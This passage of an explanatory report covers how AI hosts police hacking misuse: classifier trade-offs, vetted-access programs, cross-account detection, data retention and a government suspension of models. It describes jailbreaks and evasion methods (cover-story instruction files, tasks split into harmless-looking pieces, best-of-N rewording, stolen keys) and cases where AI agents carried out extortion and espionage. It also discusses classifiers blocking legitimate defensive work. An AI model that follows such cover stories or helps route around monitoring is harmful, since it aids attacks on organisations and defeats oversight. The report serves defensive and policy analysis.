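The last row shows what a wider safety margin might look like. Compared with the first row, the host stops four more attacks and interrupts 29,997 more harmless sessions, or about 7,500 for each extra attack stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack would do compared with an interruption. The margin is easy to defend if the attack would shut down a hospital and the interruption means a slightly worse answer from an older model, but much harder to defend if the interruption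 affects the hospital's own security team during an attack.

If a host closed every account flagged in the first row, it would expel about 210 honest customers for each attacker, assuming one session per customer. Fallback is a proportionate response to a single weak signal, but closing an account calls for more evidence.

A second check can supply some of that evidence, which is one advantage of Fable 5's two-step design. Suppose a probe produced the flags in the first row, and a second model then cleared 95% of the harmless sessions while keeping 98% of the attacks. About 93 attacks and 1,000 harmless sessions would remain flagged, so roughly one flag in 12 would be an attack. The gain would be smaller if both steps often made the same mistakes, as they might when a defender pastes in real attack commands.

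### Comparing hosts

OpenAI also combines refusal training with classifiers. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI described automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious hacking activity. It acknowledged that similar restrictions had made good-faith work harder, and warned that developers and security professionals might notice the new restrictions while it adjusted them.

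The available figures suggest that OpenAI has interrupted ordinary work less often than Anthropic has. The classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on FrontierBench, according to thezvi, while those on Opus 5 still triggered on 5% of tasks. But in OpenAI's own test, Sol refused far fewer jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra later did. These figures don't show which company's safeguards are more secure, because OpenAI's refusal rate and Anthropic's bounty results come from different attacks on different tasks.

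Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. An early draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's level depends on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools would, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it.

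Under the draft, the same output can be critical at one time and trivial at another. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner detects it. On this scale, a hosted model's safeguards matter less as freely available models catch up, because blocking a task that anyone can do elsewhere mainly inconveniences the host's customers.

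### The defenders' complaint and the hosts' reply

Security workers argue that blocking hurts them more than it hurts attackers. An attacker can switch to an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, while a defender who relies on a hosted model may lose its help in the middle of an attack.

The Hugging Face incident is their best example. With AI help, the company reconstructed the sequence of events across its systems in about a day, instead of the three or four it used to take, according to *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, the SANS Institute's account of a panel of security experts. It got that help only because it could run an open-weight model itself. Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief of research, advises other organisations to keep such a model in reserve on their own machines and check it before they need it.

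Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, argues for a broader change, in which each organisation would choose its own safeguards and could temporarily lift particular ones under authorised circumstances. Otherwise, it says, evidence that triggers the provider's safeguards could derail an investigation, whether or not the adversary intended it. This would work well for a model that an organisation runs itself. On a hosted model open to everyone, a thief could lift the safeguards just as easily, unless the host first checked who was asking.

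thezvi defends the current approach in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without the safeguards the public would not have got Mythos and would still be using Opus for everything, so a model that falls back to Opus some of the time is an improvement. This is convincing for most users. It offers little to security workers, who get the older model for the tasks where the newer one is most useful, but it does mean that Fable 5's release did not leave them worse off.

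Anthropic also presented the strictness as temporary. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told Axios at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected harmless fallbacks to decline. They did decline with Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic has also built Mythos 5 into security products that give defenders the model's results, such as a security alert or a patch for a vulnerability, without giving them access to the model. It argues that users of these products have far less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack than users with direct access. This approach suits routine work such as scanning code. It is less useful to a responder with thousands of unfamiliar records, who has to ask the model new questions as the investigation develops.

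Better classifiers can still help that responder, because Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign uses and blocks them only by mistake. But it blocks penetration testing and exploit writing on purpose, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would block them. To allow lawful work of this kind and stop criminal uses, the host has to know something about the person asking, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI make exceptions for users they have checked.

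## Who may use the less restricted models, and how are they checked?

Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted access, in which a user proves who they are and what work they do, and the company relaxes its hacking safeguards for that user's account. OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber or, more recently, Daybreak. Anthropic started with two schemes, Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program, and combined them in October 2026.

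### How the schemes developed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. People who passed an identity check had fewer requests blocked, and security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invite-only group. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could look for flaws in compiled software without the source code, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still refuses to do for the public.

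OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server for testing it, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

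In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers from a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The test measures how often a model complies, not how good its help is. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its classifiers on and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%. The main obstacle to this kind of work was therefore the model's refusal training, which Blue left in place.

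Anthropic took a narrower approach with Project Glasswing. In April it gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company picked organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

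The original Cyber Verification Program served security teams outside that group. It reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not cover Mythos, which the October version includes.

| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Individuals and organisations that apply, in some regions only | Organisations whose software many others depend on | Individuals (lowest tier only) and organisations that apply |
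| Scale | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as announced in April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Up to 75 or 25 users per organisation in the two upper tiers |
| Models | Blue: general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals. Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
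| Main checks | Identity, intended use, account security | Importance of the software, security requirements | Identity, type of work, track record in the upper tiers, security controls |
| Present state | Open to applications | Members are moving to the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program | Open to applications |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October, and applicants choose the one that fits their work. The details below come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants.

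| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
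| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Penetration testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is attacking systems | Organisations that can show they have authority to test such systems |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a track record, such as an accreditation or a past test report | Also a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
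| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Login that resists phishing, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

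Every tier bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Classifiers also stay on in some form, and Anthropic warns that they may block work that a tier allows.

### One application, step by step

The security firm in the earlier example, which tests a manufacturer's network, would need Red Team Access. An administrator applies once for the whole firm.

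The firm then proves its identity with its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's checks on individuals are similar. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the identity company Persona runs them and that they combine a government ID with signals such as the state of the applicant's device.

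Proving purpose takes more work. An established firm can qualify with a single item, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year and have two testers with recognised certificates. It must also publish information about its services and supply a client reference or a redacted contract or test report from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

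If the firm qualifies only for Defense Access at first, Anthropic grants that while it considers the rest. But even Red Team Access covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test the manufacturer's network, the firm needs further approval for each service it sells. This is usually a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client cannot prompt it, receiving only finished work such as a report.

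Once an application is approved, the administrator turns on access for members of the team it names. Anthropic retains their data by default and requires that its staff be able to review conversations its automated systems flag, although some organisations are exempt. Under OpenAI's scheme, a customer that breaks the terms must cover claims that third parties bring against OpenAI as a result, without the usual limit on the customer's liability.

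Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw the firm's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If the firm goes over its user limit, all its workspaces lose access to the program until it is back under the limit. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if they turn off the required account protection, and they then have to verify their identity again.

Honest users sometimes lose access by mistake. In August, several people described this on OpenAI's user forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had used Daybreak Blue for over a month before losing access without warning. Support blamed a technical fault and told the user to reapply, but the user failed the new eligibility check, and support could not restore the earlier approval. OpenAI has since acknowledged an error in its verification process and apologised,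 but it does not guarantee that affected users will regain access. A few forum posts don't show how common the problem was, but suddenly losing access during a security incident could do as much damage as an overcautious classifier.

### What the checks establish

An identity check shows that an account belongs to a real person or company, and proof of purpose shows that they have done lawful security work before, but neither shows what they will do next. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, states that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

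The checks are still worth having. A criminal can invent a job description in minutes, but building a year-old company with certified testers and a real client takes much longer. An approved user who commits a crime has left a name and address with the host, which should deter some people and would help investigators. These benefits are weakest in Defense Access, where applicants supply the least evidence, so Anthropic unlocks the least there.

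Even at a vetted company, a careless tester could point an agent at the wrong network, or a dishonest one could use it to steal. Background checks and user limits reduce this risk, but Anthropic relies largely on applicants' own word that the background checks are done. It can enforce some other requirements directly. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until the required security settings are in place. Anthropic also asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but this general promise doesn't prove that the owner of a particular target has agreed.

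A thief can also take over an approved account. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes attackers who hijack companies' AI access and resell it, leaving some victims with bills of over $100,000 in a day. Markovic covers AI accounts in general, but an account with fewer hacking safeguards would presumably be worth more to a criminal. Judging by the August test, a Red account would be worth more than a Blue one, which gave almost no extra help with the most advanced requests.

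Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak both emphasize login security. Many programs connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that anyone who copies it can use. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace these keys every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived ones on December 15, 2026. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, whose secret nobody can copy to another device. It also accepts connections to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These measures make stolen passwords much less useful, but they do less against an intruder who controls an employee's computer while the employee is logged in.

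In April, members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was, according to Fortune's (2026) account of Bloomberg's reporting. The group reportedly kept using Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

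Choosing Glasswing partners more carefully would not have helped Anthropic stop this group, which got in through a supplier. A host has to control everyone who can reach the model, including its own contractors. The case also doesn't show how approved users behave, because the group was never vetted. Figures on how many approved users a host has removed for misuse would be more informative, but Anthropic's guide to the program doesn't include any.

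### Wide or narrow access

OpenAI argues for giving these models to as many legitimate defenders as possible. Attackers are already experimenting with AI, and existing models can find vulnerabilities, so OpenAI thinks defenders of every size need help now. It doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it can increasingly automate.

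Anthropic initially argued for restricting Mythos because it could not yet release the model safely. In June it said that it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model on general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Until such safeguards existed, it would give priority to the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Anthropic agreed that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced tools eventually. The two companies therefore differed mainly over how quickly to widen access and who should get it first.

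Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. It had said in June that the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. This strengthens the case for giving access first to the companies that maintain the most important software, because they can repair what they find. Other defenders also have systems to repair, though, so it is a poor reason to keep them waiting.

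A long restriction also becomes less useful as attackers gain access to comparable models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5, came out in November, about five months later. A defender whom Anthropic admitted in October had the Mythos models for about a month before attackers could download something similar.

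The companies' policies have since moved closer together. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can now apply for Mythos through Defense Access, while OpenAI has become more selective with its strongest security model. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber would at first go to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

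### Two companies as gatekeepers

Under either policy, two private companies decide which defenders get the strongest hosted models, and some of their criteria leave much to their judgement. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with the company's preference for objective criteria. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes.

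Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. The companies have a reason for some secrecy, since a detailed explanation would also teach criminals how to pass. Letting applicants appeal to an independent reviewer would address much of this problem without publishing the checks, but neither company's guidance offers such an appeal.

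Only organisations can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, which excludes a lone penetration tester, however skilled, but OpenAI's August announcement opened both Daybreak tiers to individuals. A small hospital or water company may have nobody who could use a hacking model well, so an approved firm that does the work for it would be more useful than an account. Anthropic has begun sending engineers to help defenders of critical infrastructure, and it offers free scans to open-source projects. This support reaches people an application process would miss, although Anthropic still chooses many of the recipients.

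Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates, and the risk that someone could divert the applicant's access or compel it to hand that access over. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, have received access to Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But the US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access, so a European electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level depends on the judgement of both a foreign company and a foreign government. Washington can also interrupt access after approval, as the export controls on Mythos 5 showed. The company therefore has reason to keep an open-weight model available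 on its own machines, as the SANS Institute's Rob T. Lee advises for incident response.

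## Can a host see an attack that is spread over many requests and accounts?

A host can vet customers to learn who holds each account, and use safety classifiers to block individual requests as they arrive. An attacker can get past both by using an approved or stolen account and splitting the work into requests that look harmless. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The host can notice that the two may be part of one attack only if it keeps both conversations and compares them.

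### How a host finds a pattern

A host can get stronger evidence of an attack by comparing sessions. As an invented example, suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless sessions but only 30% of an attacker's sessions, because the attacker disguises the work. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 50 sessions a harmless account would collect one flag on average and the attacker's account would collect 15. If the host investigated every account with eight or more flags, it would catch this attacker about 99% of the time and investigate fewer than one in 100,000 harmless accounts.

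Real accounts are harder to separate, because the calculation assumes that flags on harmless activity occur at random. Most of a penetration tester's sessions resemble attacks, so an honest tester would soon pass the threshold. An attacker can also open 50 accounts and use each one once, so that none gets more than one flag. The host then has to link the accounts, for example by matching their network addresses, payment details or instructions.

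Some jailbreaks can also be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through.

At Anthropic, automated systems search the traffic and a team called Threat Intelligence investigates serious cases. Between March 2025 and March 2026 the company banned 832 accounts for hacking misuse found this way. It summarised each account's activity, compared the summaries, and used the results to update its classifiers and probes. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise the AI's work rather than by technical skill. A host can judge this only from a long stretch of activity.

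When investigators confirm an attack, the host can ban the accounts and warn the victims. A ban takes away the model, but the attacker keeps any data, passwords and access already gained. Two cases from 2025 show how much an attacker can gain before being banned.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counts at least 17 organisations potentially affected within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

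The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions to read in every session. The file contained attack methods, rules for choosing targets, and a cover story that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and disguised malware as Microsoft programs. It then sorted the stolen records, worked out how much to demand based on the victims' finances, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

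Any one of these sessions could have passed for a contracted test. The cover story was much less plausible across the whole month, because the activity ended with a ransom note, which an ordinary testing contract would not involve.

The Hacker News (2025) dated the thefts to July, but Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June. Anthropic published the case in August without giving the day the campaign began or the day it banned the accounts. The ban came after the criminal had stolen the data and made the demands. Anthropic then began building a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method, and shared technical details with partners.

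### The espionage campaign

The second campaign was the Chinese espionage operation in which AI agents did most of the tactical work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, but the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives no starting date. The report lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

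The group built a framework that broke each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The framework kept the overall plan outside the model, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests.

People made the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. In another, Claude searched a stolen database for two to six hours before a person approved what to take.

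Anthropic says it detected the group because the attack was sustained. At its peak the framework sent several requests per second, more than a person could type. It also sent Claude far more data than Claude wrote back, from which investigators concluded that the model was analysing stolen files.

Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims where it judged this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which it had detected too late to prevent. The bans may not have ended the spying, because there was evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Anthropic may have protected other targets, but no one can tell how many of the remaining attempts would have succeeded.

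The group took a risk by using a hosted model, as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out, because this left a detailed record of its methods with an American company. Anthropic would have had nothing to find if the group had run the same attack with a private model.

### Attacks found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all five of its main hacking cases, the attackers had already stolen data.

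| Attackers | Targets | Harm before Anthropic intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email taken from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company |
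| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 organisations | Student records, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses |
| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Access to at least 14 of them; records of party members and donors |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI company's access keys |

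If a host needs several days of traffic to recognise a campaign, the first victims will already have lost their data. One of the ShinyHunters breaches took hours from first access to bulk theft, and in another the attackers went from one stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The host can still protect later victims, because the campaigns lasted for weeks.

Stolen API keys helped the attackers stay hidden. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the attacks blended into the owners' ordinary traffic. In such cases the host sees requests from a known and possibly vetted customer, so it has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed.

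Anthropic is more optimistic about detecting influence operations, such as networks of fake news sites. It often sees people planning them before they publish anything, and it stopped several before they found an audience. A hacking campaign gives less warning, because preparation and theft can happen on the same afternoon.

These cases can't show how often monitoring works, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and an attack it stopped on the first day would be less notable. Some of the 832 banned accounts may belong to attackers who never reached a victim.

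The hacking cases all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or the Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period, and the count would not include attacks that Anthropic failed to detect.

### Thirty days of stored traffic

Some business customers had a zero data retention arrangement, under which a host deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each request, but nobody can go back and compare requests from different days.

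Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, use them only for safety purposes and not train models on them. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or legal duty requires keeping it longer. The company also uses the stored traffic to find and reduce false positives.

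Thirty days would cover most of the activist's campaign but less of a slow intrusion lasting several months, unless an early request was flagged and Anthropic kept it.

The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon keeps the data and does the human review itself. It does not have to share Fable 5.1 traffic with Anthropic, according to an announcement reposted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. An attacker who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service would therefore leave part of the record with each company, and neither could see the whole pattern without the other's help.

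Similarly, OpenAI normally keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days and lets approved customers exclude their content. The companies differed over whether those customers could keep zero retention on the most capable models.

### The customers' objections

Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. Many companies accepted the security argument but said they could not comply. Banks, law firms and drug makers hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains.

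OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) made the same objection and previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts and answers stay on machines that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a ban.

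OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe-risk activity. Its staff can then read content that the classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises written notice in advance, which would warn a guilty customer.

Anthropic changed its approach in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of hacking, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. The customer can store that traffic in its own cloud account and have its own staff review the flags, so that no one at Anthropic reviews them. The scheme entered public beta in November, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

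For now, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, while the 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. On Amazon's services, this exception runs until December 31. The classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse.

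The new arrangement works best when the customer would want to stop the activity. If a thief steals a bank's key, for example, the bank wants to know at once, and its own security team can judge best whether the activity is normal. The same is true if an employee misuses the bank's account, or an agent keeps working after being told to stop. But if the customer is the attacker, it learns from the flags it receives which behaviour to avoid. OpenAI's version has an advantage here because OpenAI also gets a signal and can use it to decide whether to act.

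Separate storage may also make accounts harder to compare. Anthropic argued for retaining data partly because serious attacks can run across several accounts. Software that examines one company's data can link the accounts within that company. The activist, however, switched between keys. If those keys had belonged to companies with separate stores, a host would have had to combine weak signals from all of them.

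Both companies limit these schemes to business customers they consider eligible, so an openly criminal customer is less likely. The compromise is reasonable for those customers but would be a poor rule for anonymous accounts, where the host may be the only honest party with access to the record.

### What no single host can see

An attacker can divide the work among several hosts. The criminal who attacked AI companies stole keys for models from more than one provider, and the activist had different models check the findings. If one host's model finds a flaw and another host's model writes the exploit, each host has only part of the evidence, and the plan connecting the parts may exist only in the attacker's framework. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

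Some criminals hide users by reselling cheap access to a model through stolen keys, replacing each key when it stops working. Many buyers' requests then seem to the host to come from the company that owns the key. One group that advertised discounted Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to another model, stole their Anthropic logins and sold those to other resellers. Anthropic can ban a stolen account, but the reseller still has its customers and a supply of new keys.

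When the model runs on a private server, no host has any record of the attack. Public frameworks such as PentAGI already supply much of the software that the espionage group had to build, and several of the 2026 attackers used these frameworks or versions of them. The same framework would work without a hosted account if an open-weight model replaced Claude. Google's threat researchers have also found early malware that uses AI on the infected machine, according to Just Security. If the model also runs on that machine, only the machine's owner has a chance of noticing the attack.

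A ban can push an attacker in this direction. Bans are most useful when the hosted model is much better than the attacker's alternative, and the availability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to download has narrowed that gap.

### What hosts share

Hosts can see more of a spread-out attack if they share what they know. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic informed the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Its September 2026 report listed network addresses, web domains and malware names so that other companies could search their own records for the same attackers.

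Anthropic also used public reporting to find a large group of accounts belonging to North Korean workers, who were using Claude to get and keep jobs under false identities. It then found more of these accounts through private exchanges with other organisations.

In June 2026, when the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, and let officials test new safeguards. It also promised to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which an executive order had established that month.

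These exchanges help most after a host has understood an attack. A network address is useful only until the attacker rents another server, which can take minutes. To catch a campaign while it is still divided among several hosts, the hosts would have to share weaker signals, such as an account that looks suspicious but may belong to an honest penetration tester. They would then be giving competitors information about innocent customers, and one host's mistaken suspicion could lead all of them to cut off a security firm.

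## Can a released model be switched off?

A host that recognises an attack can ban the accounts behind it. It can also cut off every user of a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 on an order from the US government, three days after releasing the two models affected, its newest. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

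### From release to return

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the government.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Paganini reported in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (2026). It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick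 threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The company disabled both models for everyone the same day.

Mythos 5 came back first. In a second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick dropped its licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but he gave no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had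 committed to work with the government on standards for releases, but he gave no details.

On June 30 a third letter told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes the letter. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means the technology reaching someone who should not have it. By then Anthropic had added the stricter classifier that blocks Amazon's technique.

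Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, after 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Within days, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before.

### The arguments over the order

The government never published the June 12 letter, so its case is known only from leaks and later statements. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

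Press accounts of the letter differ. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Reuters reported that Lutnick cited the risk of Chinese and Russian military intelligence exploiting the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be right if the letter named the danger but gave no evidence for it.

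The timing of the order is easier to explain. It came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for New American Security. Amazon's report had convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking the model's dangerous abilities were about to follow, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. That is a reasonable argument for acting before the facts are clear, because a government can end a suspension after three weeks but cannot take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained. The model behind Fable 5 was also far better at writing exploits than earlier public models, so a jailbreak that worked on many tasks would have been serious.

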